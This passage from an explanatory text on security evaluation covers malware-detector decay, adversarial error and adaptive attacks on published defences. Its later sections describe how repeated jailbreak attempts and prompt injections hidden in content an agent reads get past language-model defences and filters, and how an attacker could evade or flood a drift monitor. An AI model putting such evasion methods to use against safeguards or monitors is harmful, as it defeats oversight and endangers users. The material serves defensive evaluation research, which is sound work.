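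A classifier can also do well under ordinary distribution shift and fail almost completely under attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 706 image classifiers, most of them trained to resist attacks. Part of the comparison used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and shifted versions with new photographs and images degraded by fog, blur or noise. The table converts the paper's results for two models into error rates. Among the models trained to resist attacks, the first had the lowest adversarial error on ordinary photographs. The second was trained to cope with degraded images.

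| | Trained against attacks | Trained for degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case error, ordinary photographs | 6.75% | 3.44% |
| Average-case error, shifted photographs | 23.96% | 16.46% |
| Adversarial error, ordinary photographs | 29.24% | 99.00% |
| Adversarial error, shifted photographs | 55.51% | 99.50% |

The model trained for degraded images did better on both average-case measures, but the attack made it misclassify 99% of photographs. A buyer who tested the two models only on fog and blur would have chosen the wrong one for a setting with an attacker.

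The other model's adversarial error almost doubled when the attack started from shifted photographs. Across the CIFAR-10 models trained against the same type of attack, the share of photographs on which a model withstood attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points. Adversarial error, like average-case error, therefore depends on the distribution of starting points. It also depends on the choice of attack. One model ranked 70th against the attack it had trained for, but third when Li and colleagues combined results for shifted photographs with results for six unfamiliar attacks.

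### Who chooses the starting point?

To compute the usual robustness score, a tester draws an input at random from the natural test set and then searches for the worst small change to it. Goodfellow's *A Research Agenda* calls this score "expectimax", since it takes an expectation over starting points and a maximum over changes, and argues that it is not a true worst case. Many attackers can also choose the starting point.

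Adversarial error is still the right score for attackers who cannot choose freely which input to alter. In his example, face recognition guards a door, and an intruder can wear glasses with frames patterned to fool it. The adversarial error is then roughly the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. If it is small, a criminal organisation may struggle to find somebody with both a suitable face and the skills for the job. But a person spreading fake images to harm a politician can choose from many suitable images and needs only one to get past the detector.

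In the test-set attack, the attacker finds a natural input that the classifier gets wrong and submits it repeatedly, without altering it. If he tries natural inputs in random order and the average-case error rate is r, he needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. Goodfellow gives the example of a classifier with an error rate of 2% and an attacker who may submit 10,000 inputs, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate to about 99.5%.

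Goodfellow gives the error rate under attack as (m − 1/r)/m, where m is the number of inputs and r is the classifier's error rate on natural inputs. To keep the error rate under attack to 5% with m = 10,000, r must be roughly 0.0001, or one mistake in about 10,000 natural inputs. He thinks many tasks are too ambiguous for any classifier to be that accurate.

The true requirement is even stricter. The formula uses the average number of tries, which works well when that number is small compared with m. When the two are similar, the error rate depends heavily on luck, because an attacker who finds one of the classifier's mistakes early can repeat it for the rest of the deployment. With r = 0.0001, an attacker has a 37% chance of finding no mistake in 10,000 tries, but the error rate averaged over all attackers is also about 37%. Reducing that average to 5% requires an r of about 0.00001.

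An attacker who needs one specific wrong class has a harder task. Goodfellow's rough estimate divides r by the number of classes, so with ten classes the 50 tries become 500. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a separate class, the attack hardly works. Spam and malware filters are at the other extreme because they have only two classes, and the attacker wants the harmless one.

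### Which defences help against a repeated mistake?

In Goodfellow's analysis, adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered, does not stop the test-set attack. It seldom lowers r on natural inputs and often raises it. For example, an attacker submitting unaltered photographs to the two models in the table above would need about 15 tries to find a mistake by the model trained against attacks, and about 29 for the other. Goodfellow makes the same criticism of defences with a mathematical certificate that keep the classifier fixed and leave some natural errors in place. He still considers both kinds of defence useful against a change in the distribution of inputs.

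Random outputs complicate the attack, because a mistake may not happen again when the attacker repeats the input. He has to estimate an error rate for each input he has tried, then decide whether to keep using the one with the highest rate or search for a better one. But if there is any input for which the true class is not the classifier's most probable answer, the classifier gets that input wrong at least half the time. Goodfellow concludes that, in this case, randomness can reduce the long-run error rate only to about 50%.

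Abstention, where a classifier declines to decide on doubtful inputs, also helps less than one might expect. The classifier makes fewer outright mistakes, so r falls and the search takes longer, but the attacker can still find and repeat any mistake that remains.

Goodfellow proposes a model that keeps changing after deployment. The simplest version memorises every input and abstains whenever one is repeated. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the attacker's success rate cannot exceed r. Goodfellow points out the weaknesses of this defence. The model would also abstain on legitimate repeats, such as a newsletter sent to thousands of people, and an attacker can avoid repeats by making each copy slightly different. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect thousands of distinct mistakes in advance and use each one once, for an error rate of 100%.

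He offers the memorising model as proof that some changing model can beat every fixed one against at least one attack. He is "fairly confident" that successful defences will need to change during use, but doubts that this will be enough without other measures such as abstention and limits on the number of queries. His case against fixed models is stronger than his case for any particular replacement, because the case against fixed models follows from simple arithmetic once the attacker can choose inputs and see the results.

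### How success grows with the number of tries

Many attackers need to succeed only once. If each try succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − r)^k. When r is 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. An attacker using an automated script may consider 5,000 tries a small number.

This formula applies to one target with one value of r. Researchers usually test many targets and report the average success rate, which grows more slowly with the number of tries than the formula predicts from the average r. Suppose tries succeed 1% of the time against half of the targets and 0.001% of the time against the other half. The average r is about 0.5%, for which the formula predicts that the attacker will break 99.3% of the targets after 1,000 tries at each. The attacker will actually break almost all of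 the easy half and about 1% of the hard half, or 50.5% of all targets.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in attacks on language models. They reanalysed tests from 2024 in which other researchers repeatedly tried to jailbreak several models, that is, to get them to comply with 159 harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average over all requests followed a power law, which falls much more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a power law arises when enough requests have success rates very close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed and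 there was no group of very hard ones.

A tester can predict the result of a larger attack from how success rates vary across requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the attack success rate as the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts works. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates of individual requests. Under this fit, the share of requests for which every attempt fails is proportional to N^(−α) for large N. The fitted curve determines α, which is small when many requests have success rates near zero.

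For example, suppose 40% of requests still have not succeeded after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts each, that share should fall to 40% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 16%, so the attack success rate should rise from 60% to 84%. A tester who assumed that all requests were equally hard would predict 99.99%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They warn that the fitted curve is specific to the combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so the prediction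 may fail if the requests change.

### When the tries are not independent

If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a message helps the attacker only if that message gets through. Sending one blocked message 1,000 times counts as a single try. Slight variations on a message tend to fail together for the same reason, so 1,000 of them may be worth only a few independent tries. In both cases, the formula overstates the attacker's chances.

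The calculation understates the attacker's chances if he learns from his failures, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with his test messages. An operator who closes an account after several blocked messages lowers those chances, because the number of tries then depends on how many fail.

Because outputs are random, an evaluation must also define what counts as success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule, under which one success in k attempts is enough, with a stricter rule under which all k attempts must succeed. Suppose an attack on one request works 30% of the time. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%, while the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.0006%. The usual rule suits a criminal who wants a single set of instructions and can recognise a good answer. Someone who sells a jailbreak needs it to work for his customers too, so the stricter rule fits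 him better. A high attack success rate under the usual rule therefore does not mean that the attack is reliable.

### What a sample and a search can prove

A random sample gives upper and lower confidence bounds on the average-case error. If a spam filter misses 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn spam messages, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. If it misses none of 3,000, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Both results hold only for the distribution the sample came from, but they require no assumptions about how the filter works.

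A search for attacks can show that a classifier fails on some inputs, but it can't rule out failures it didn't find. Each successful attack proves that the classifier gets that input wrong, so the adversarial error is at least as high as the share of inputs on which the search succeeded. Bai and colleagues (2023) note that every attack method gives an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and that a lower bound requires certification, a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an input will work. When a search fails, it may simply have missed an attack. A 100-word message with a free choice among 10,000 words for each position has 10^400 possible versions, so a tester who has tried a million of them has covered only a tiny fraction. Those million are also not a random sample of the messages a future attacker will send, so the tester can't use them to calculate a confidence interval.

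Testers can still use statistics to bound the success rate of a particular attack. If an automated attack with random settings fails in 100 independent runs against the same target, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate per run is below 3%. That bound applies only to this attack with its current search method and budget, and a better attack may succeed on its first run. Published defences that withstood existing attacks have often failed against new ones designed specifically for them.

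The adversarial errors of 29.24% and 55.51% in the table above are therefore minimum values, and a stronger attack could raise them. The average-case errors next to them are estimates with a margin of error, so they could be slightly too high or too low.

### The security evaluation curve

No single number can describe the performance of a classifier that may face attackers of different strengths. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, therefore ask designers to work through a series of "what if" scenarios before release. They argue that cross-validation, the standard practice of repeatedly splitting the collected data into training and test parts, cannot show how a classifier will perform under attack because it assumes the data are i.i.d.

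In their procedure, the designer first writes down a threat model. From this he works out what the best attack would do to the data, including whether it changes the proportion of hostile inputs, what share of each class it affects, and how it alters the features. He then builds test sets with those changes and leaves everything else as it was. Suppose a spammer can lower scores by one point but does so for only 30% of his messages. The filter in the running example misses 15% of those messages and 2% of the rest, or 5.9% overall.

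Repeating the test at increasing attack strengths gives a security evaluation curve, which plots performance against attack strength. Biggio and Roli recommend this curve in their later review. The table gives its points for the filter above and for a second invented filter that misses more spam at first but has fewer messages close to its threshold.

| Largest reduction in score per message | Spam missed by first filter | Spam missed by second filter |
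|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 5% |
| 1 point | 15% | 11% |
| 2 points | 28% | 17% |
| 3 points | 41% | 23% |
| 4 points | 54% | 29% |

The row for 0 points gives the average-case error, and the later rows give the adversarial error for spammers who can make larger changes. If the spammer could turn any message into any other, both filters' error would reach 100%, which is the worst-case error. The first filter is better only against spammers who can barely lower a message's score. The ranking of Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy and naive Bayes filters reversed in the same way once spammers added well-chosen words.

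The horizontal axis can show whatever limits the attacker in practice, such as the number of words he adds or attempts he makes. Feng and colleagues' curve shows the attack success rate as the number of attempts, N, increases. Attackers with different knowledge need separate curves, because an attacker who has a copy of the filter can do as much damage with a few words as an attacker without one does with many.

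A curve also makes exaggerated claims easier to spot. A developer who reports only that his filter withstands a one-point change may have picked the last strength at which it does well, and a curve would show the error rising sharply just beyond it. But the error at every strength above zero is measured by searching for attacks, so the true error may be higher, and a weak attack can make a poor classifier's curve look flat.

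## How much accuracy do malware detectors lose after deployment?

A malware detector trained on one year of Android apps can lose about half of its F1 score on apps from the next four years, and the usual laboratory test does not show this loss. Researchers measure it using large archives of dated programs, training a detector on programs from one period and testing it on later ones.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2019 conference paper, uses 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018. The apps came from AndroZoo, a public archive, and the labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. The study excluded apps flagged by one to three products.

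The two detectors tested, Drebin and DeepDrebin, read an app without running it and record features such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin passes these features to a linear classifier, while DeepDrebin uses a neural network.

### Three conditions for a realistic test

Kan and colleagues set three conditions. The first is that every training app must be older than every test app. Cross-validation splits the collection at random, regardless of date. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split puts members of almost every family on both sides, and the detector scores well by recognising relatives of programs it was trained on. In use, it would also have to detect malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

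The second condition is that the malicious and harmless apps in each test period come from the same dates. Researchers often get the two classes from different archives. If the malware is older, a detector can do well by learning to tell old apps from new ones, because only the harmless apps could contain system functions that Android introduced later.

The third condition is that the share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the wild. For Android, estimates from industry telemetry, a measurement study and a Google report range from 6% to 10%, although 16.3% of the AndroZoo archive was malicious in 2023. Kan and colleagues chose 10%.

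As with spam filters, precision and F1 depend on the share of apps that are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 90 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.77. If 900 are malicious, it catches 810 and raises 5 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.94.

The table gives F1 for both detectors with 10% malware in the training and test sets.

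| How the tester chose the apps | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by tenfold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Only the last row meets all three conditions. Drebin scored lower when the two classes came from different periods than it did in the realistic test, so a badly designed test can understate performance as well as overstate it.

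When malware makes up 90% of both the training and test sets, Drebin and DeepDrebin each score 0.98 in cross-validation. Time-ordered testing at that ratio still gives 0.80 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. A time-ordered test with an unrealistic malware ratio would therefore miss most of the loss.

The F1 of 0.36 reported for DeepDrebin seems inconsistent with the paper's error counts. Over the four test years, DeepDrebin missed 13,180 malicious apps and raised 4,711 false alarms, while Drebin missed 13,251 and raised 3,201. About a tenth of the roughly 200,000 test apps were malicious, so DeepDrebin's error counts imply an F1 of about 0.45. Either figure is a large drop from cross-validation, but the table is weak evidence that the neural network did worse than Drebin.

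### Measuring decay over time

A single F1 score for four years also doesn't show when the losses happened. Kan and colleagues therefore plot F1 month by month and take the area under the line, scaled so that a detector that is perfect every month scores 1. They call this Area Under Time (AUT). If f(k) is the F1 score in month k and there are N months, AUT is the sum of (f(k) + f(k+1))/2 for k from 1 to N − 1, divided by N − 1.

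Over 48 months, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and DeepDrebin's was 0.49. AUT is an average, so detectors with very different monthly scores can have the same AUT. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6, and so does a steady 0.6. The extended paper therefore also reports AUT for shorter windows.

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
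| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The neural network held up better in the second year and worse in the third. The 2019 version of the study, which had less data, suggested that deep learning was more resistant to decay, but Kan and colleagues now say this does not hold consistently over the longer period.

Scores vary much more when measured over three-month windows. Drebin's started at 0.75, fell to 0.31 in early 2017, rose to 0.55 in the summer of 2018 and then dropped to 0.14 in the last three months of that year. An operator who checked the detector in September 2018 might have concluded that its decline had ended.

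The third condition doesn't fix the share of malware in the training set, so developers can change it to trade one kind of error for another. Kan and colleagues tuned this share on the last four months of the training year and chose 55% for Drebin. Over the four test years, this cut the number of missed malicious apps from 13,251 to 10,409 but raised false alarms from 3,201 to 12,053, and AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. Monthly retraining on every new app raised AUT far more, to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, but required 201,490 new labels.

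### Is Android typical?

Kan and colleagues found much less decay in detectors for Windows programs and PDF files. They trained a Windows detector on three months of programs from early 2017 and tested it on the next 21 months, where it had an AUT of 0.80. A detector for malicious PDF files, trained on four weeks of data from 2012, had an AUT of 0.97 over the following ten weeks. The researchers suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format is stable. The PDF test was also short, which left little time for change.

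Most of the loss in the Windows result came at the start of 2018, and the dataset's creators had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 part. Some of the apparent change in malware over time was therefore due to how they chose the files.

The fall is even steeper in newer Android data. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors, including Drebin and DeepDrebin, on apps from a collection of 224,965 that spans 2021 to 2024. The average F1 was 0.80 in the first month after training and 0.27 over three years. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, had the highest F1 in the first month (0.83) but the lowest three-year average (0.24). A buyer who compared the seven on fresh data would have ranked it first, and would have ranked last the detector with the highest three-year average (0.36), because its first-month F1 was only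 0.77.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for 2014 to 2018, because McFadden and colleagues took apps only from Google's store and counted an app as malicious if two antivirus products flagged it, whereas Kan and colleagues required four. Their result does show that more recent detector designs still lose accuracy after deployment.

### Files that every antivirus product missed

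*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent dataset for testing detectors on several file types. It describes 3,238,315 files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. To give antivirus products time to recognise new malware, Joyce and colleagues based the labels on VirusTotal scans made at least 30 days after a file's first submission. They counted a file as harmless if no product flagged it, and as malicious if at least five products from unrelated companies did.

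Their standard detector, a large set of decision trees trained one after another, caught 94.48% of the malicious test files at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, about 99% of the detector's alarms would be correct if half of the files were malicious, but only about 91% if 10% were.

The test files are at most 12 weeks newer than the training files, so the result provides little evidence about decay over years. Joyce and colleagues infer that the detector performs well despite several weeks of drift, including new versions of known families. It did worse on the test set's 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from the training data.

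They also collected a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products detected at first, but that enough did later. For these files, they report two summary measures instead of a detection rate. ROC AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against the true-positive rate as the threshold varies. Random scoring gives a ROC AUC of 0.5 and a PR AUC equal to the share of malicious files in the set.

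| Malicious files, each tested with the same 303,000 harmless files | Malicious share | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set (303,000 files) | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Families absent from training (2,709 files) | 0.9% | | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set (6,315 files) | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

Part of the fall in PR AUC from 0.9971 to 0.5722 (last column) comes from the smaller share of malicious files. Joyce and colleagues prefer PR AUC here because ROC AUC makes detectors look too good when malicious files are rare. But ROC AUC is fairer for comparing sets with different shares of malicious files, because the share does not affect it. By that measure, the chance that the detector ranks a malicious file below a harmless one rises about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. The challenge set is also harder than the unseen families, since its PR AUC is lower even though its larger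 share of malicious files should have raised it.

Age cannot explain this result, because Joyce and colleagues drew the challenge files from all 64 weeks, so most of them date from the same weeks as the training data. Some malware authors may have tested their files against antivirus products until nothing flagged them, while other files may have been unlike the malware those products already detected, and the labels do not distinguish the two cases.

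### From the sandbox to real machines

A detector's inputs can also differ from its training data on the first day of use, before any drift. Some detectors classify a program by what it does when it runs. Researchers usually record that behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated machine where malware can do no harm. Kaya and colleagues found that detectors trained on sandbox recordings do worse on real machines.

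Ordinary differences between computers can produce such a gap, since a program's behaviour may depend on what else is installed and what the user does. Malware authors can widen it by making their programs check for a sandbox and do nothing suspicious inside one. Training and test recordings from the same sandbox would share these peculiarities, so even a test in strict date order would not reveal the loss.

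### Does adapting to drift protect against attack?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether keeping a malware detector up to date also makes it harder to evade, and found little sign that it does.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a Windows detector designed to adapt to new malware with few labels. The detector converts each program file into an image and learns features that look alike in old and new files. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024, then updated it each month with 500 labelled newer files and tested it on the following month, repeating this five times. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

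They tried two kinds of attack. In the first, a feature-space attack, the attacker knew the whole model and made small changes to the numbers it received. There may be no working program that produces the changed numbers. In the second, the attacker saw only the detector's score and altered real program files without changing what they did. The attack success rate is the share of malicious files that got past the detector, averaged over five months and three false-positive rates from 0.5% to 2%. The table gives this rate for the weaker of two feature-space attacks.

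| Training | Unaltered malware caught | Success of feature-space attack | Success of attack on real files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Feature-space attacks on old and new files | 66.6% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Attacked versions of new files | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Attacked versions of old and new files | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

Each defence worked against the kind of attack it was trained on and gave no useful protection against the other. Protection was narrow even against the same kind of attack. When Li and colleagues allowed feature-space changes four times as large, the attack success rate against the detector in the second row rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. The defence in the last row slightly lowered the attack success rate on real files but missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware.

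The same attack got more than 90% of files past an older detector that reads raw bytes, so the 13% is not a general estimate of how often attacks on real files succeed. Li and colleagues suggest that their detector's image model and its adaptation to drift blur out small, local changes to a file. The older detector had neither, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and adaptation may not have helped at all.

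The figure may also understate the attack's success rate against this detector. To compare all nine of their models on equal terms, the researchers attacked only files that all nine had caught, which were the easiest to detect. The undefended detector missed about 30% of malware before any attack. If the attack worked on 13% of the rest, about 39% of all malicious files would get through.

McFadden and colleagues measured drift and evasion over a longer period. Their attack program learns which changes to a malicious app are likely to fool a detector. It is trained on a substitute model, receives only the real detector's verdict, and gets at most 20 tries per app. Across all the combinations of substitute and target they tested, it got 78.8% of malicious apps past the target. Again, all the detectors had caught these apps before the changes.

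Evasion became easier as detectors aged. It succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the detectors' training year, 78.7% on malware from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. An old detector misses more malware outright, and the malware it still catches is easier to disguise. One plausible reason is that the newer malware it catches tends to lie closer to its detection threshold.

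They then compared ways of maintaining the detectors. Updating meant labelling the 400 apps the detector was least certain about each month and adding them to its training data. Hardening meant adversarial training against their own attack. The table gives three-year averages, and its attack success rates are for the version of the attack that sees only the detector's verdicts.

| Maintenance | F1 | Attack success rate |
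|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.50 | 88.5% |
| Hardening once, at the start | 0.30 | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 0.48 | 20.6% |
| Hardening again with every update | 0.49 | 0.8% |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that adapting to drift and resisting attack are largely separate problems. Updating the detector almost doubled its F1 but hardly hindered the attacker, while hardening it stopped the attacker but left most of the decay in place. Ordinary updates also removed part of the protection from hardening, so a detector that is hardened only once gradually becomes easier to attack as the operator updates it.

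The very low success rates in the last column come from a comparison in which the attacker learned its strategy at the start and never changed it, while the defender kept adapting. In a separate test, a new attacker with full knowledge of the model trained against the hardened detectors and succeeded 9.9% of the time. When the researchers hardened the detectors against only half of the changes available to the attacker and then let it use all of them, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. The finding that the two problems are separate looks solid, but the 0.8% success rate would probably be higher if the attacker also adapted.

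### Attacks on the drift monitor

Some operators run a second program that withholds inputs unlike the training data so that a person can examine them. Kan and colleagues tested one such program on their Android apps. It raised Drebin's four-year AUT from 0.50 to 0.54 by withholding 29,391 apps, and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.61 by withholding 35,127.

A drift monitor is itself a classifier that sorts apps into "familiar" and "unfamiliar", so an attacker can try to evade it too. He may not need a separate method, because disguising an app to resemble harmless ones can make it look familiar to the monitor as well as harmless to the detector. Updates that use the detector's uncertainty to choose which apps a person labels are also vulnerable, because a disguised app that the detector passes with high confidence never reaches that person.

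An attacker could also set off the monitor on purpose. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can examine 80 files a day by hand. Drebin's monitor withheld about 20 apps a day, so somebody who submitted another 60 unusual but harmless apps each day would use up the analysts' time. Their test did not include an attacker of either kind, so its figures describe the monitor only under the drift already in the archive.

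### How much of the decay do adversaries cause?

No one has reliably measured how much accuracy malware detectors lose after deployment, and the usual tests are poorly suited to measuring it. Kan and colleagues trained their detectors years after the test apps were written, so no malware writer could have tried an app against those models. Malware writers may have been responding to the antivirus products and app-store checks of the time, but that response affects the test results only to the extent that it also fools Drebin. A time-ordered test therefore includes some adversarial change, but not the shift that Dalvi and colleagues modelled for spam, in which the opponent responds to the classifier being tested.

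Ordinary software change almost certainly causes part of the decay, because detectors also make more errors on harmless apps. Drebin raised 596 false alarms in the first two test years and 2,605 in the last two. Judging from its error counts and true-positive rates, the later period seems to have had nearly twice as many apps, so the false-positive rate rose from roughly 1% to roughly 2%. Developers of harmless apps have no reason to make them look malicious, so these apps had presumably changed along with Android and its programming tools.

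Most of the errors are missed malware, though, and the cause of those misses is harder to identify. A new family may exist because detectors caught the old one, because criminals found a new way to make money, or because somebody rewrote an old program for a new version of Android. McFadden and colleagues say only that drift in malware is at least partly linked to evasion, since malware writers keep changing their programs both to avoid detection and to make them work better.

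Their maintenance results suggest indirectly that the kind of disguise their attack produces accounts for little of the decay. If it caused most of the decay, hardening against that attack should have prevented much of it. Hardening raised the three-year F1 by about 3 points out of 100, while monthly updates raised it by 23. Adversaries could still contribute to the decay in other ways, because the attack makes a limited set of changes to existing apps, whereas a real author can also write a new program from scratch.

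The labels also distort the measurement. When McFadden and colleagues raised the number of antivirus products needed to call an app malicious from two to four, the share of 2022 malware that the detectors missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, even though the detectors' design and the period stayed the same. The stricter rule mainly leaves out doubtful cases, which may include the best-disguised malware.

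Malware that no antivirus product ever recognises is labelled harmless in these datasets, so when a research detector correctly flags it, the result is counted as a false positive. Researchers therefore cannot identify the most successful evasions in the data they use to measure decay.

A company could better estimate how much of its deployed detector's accuracy loss is caused by attackers if it also ran a second detector in secret, trained on the same data but with a different design. Both would scan the same new software, but attackers could test their programs only against the deployed one. If the deployed detector lost accuracy faster, after allowing for how the two designs age without an attacker, the difference would be a minimum estimate of the loss attackers caused, because a program altered to fool one detector often fools others too.

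## Why do defences pass their authors' tests and then fail?

Researchers usually test a new defence on existing attacks. Suppose they run 1,000 published attacks against a new filter and 10 get through. The 1% is a sound estimate of average-case error against past attackers, but those attackers wrote their attacks for other systems. Someone trying to beat the new filter will write different attacks, so researchers who offer the 1% as proof of security are presenting an average-case result as a worst-case one.

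Existing attacks cannot be adaptive attacks on a new defence, because their designers could not have known about it. Developers have often seen the test attacks, or similar ones, while building the defence. When they have, the 1% may be too low even for past attackers.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

This problem first became clear in research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors, from seven papers, meant to identify images that an attacker had altered. They considered an attacker who did not know there was a detector, one who knew its design but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors had believed even against the unaware attacker, and all ten failed against the fully informed one.

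Two of these detectors learned from examples of known attacks. Carlini and Wagner trained them on images of handwritten digits altered by one strong attack, and the detectors caught about 98% of new images altered by the same attack. An attacker who took the detector into account evaded it every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than before.

Testers usually look for adversarial images by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them made the gradient useless or misleading, so the usual search could no longer find adversarial images that still existed. With better searches, Athalye and colleagues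 broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The team behind one defence had measured 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran a broader attack, and accuracy fell to zero. The two defences that held up both used forms of adversarial training.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had undergone such tests, and broke every one at least in part. The defences' authors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, and call the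 fault "methodological rather than technical".

They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give the failure rate of all published defences. But they reported on every defence they selected, so they did not leave out any that survived. The original authors accepted the results in every case except one, where nobody replied. Incentives may explain part of the pattern, because an author who hopes an attack will fail has little reason to improve it after it fails.

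Peer review can miss faulty tests. Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defence accepted by a leading security conference that year, and found a bug in the code its authors had used to test it. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%. The authors changed the defence twice in response, and each time Carlini defeated the new version by changing one more line.

### Twelve defences for language models

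When researchers began testing defences for language models, many went back to using fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. Others protect agents (language models that can use tools such as email and calendars) from prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for.

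| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to what the model reads | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training | Trains the model further on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Screens text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% |
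| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% to 100% |

The table gives the main result for each defence. These results show that every defence failed, but they don't reliably show which is best because they come from several models and benchmarks.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have white-box access, those who see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the output. They used three kinds of automated attack as well as human attackers. In each case, the attacker proposes an input, observes the defended system's response, and uses it to choose the next input.

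Test results for the prompting defences depended heavily on the attack used. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday office and travel tasks, Nasr and colleagues found that the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios, while an automated search allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario succeeded in more than 95%. The next table gives the fixed attack's success rate, followed by the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working attack.

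| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

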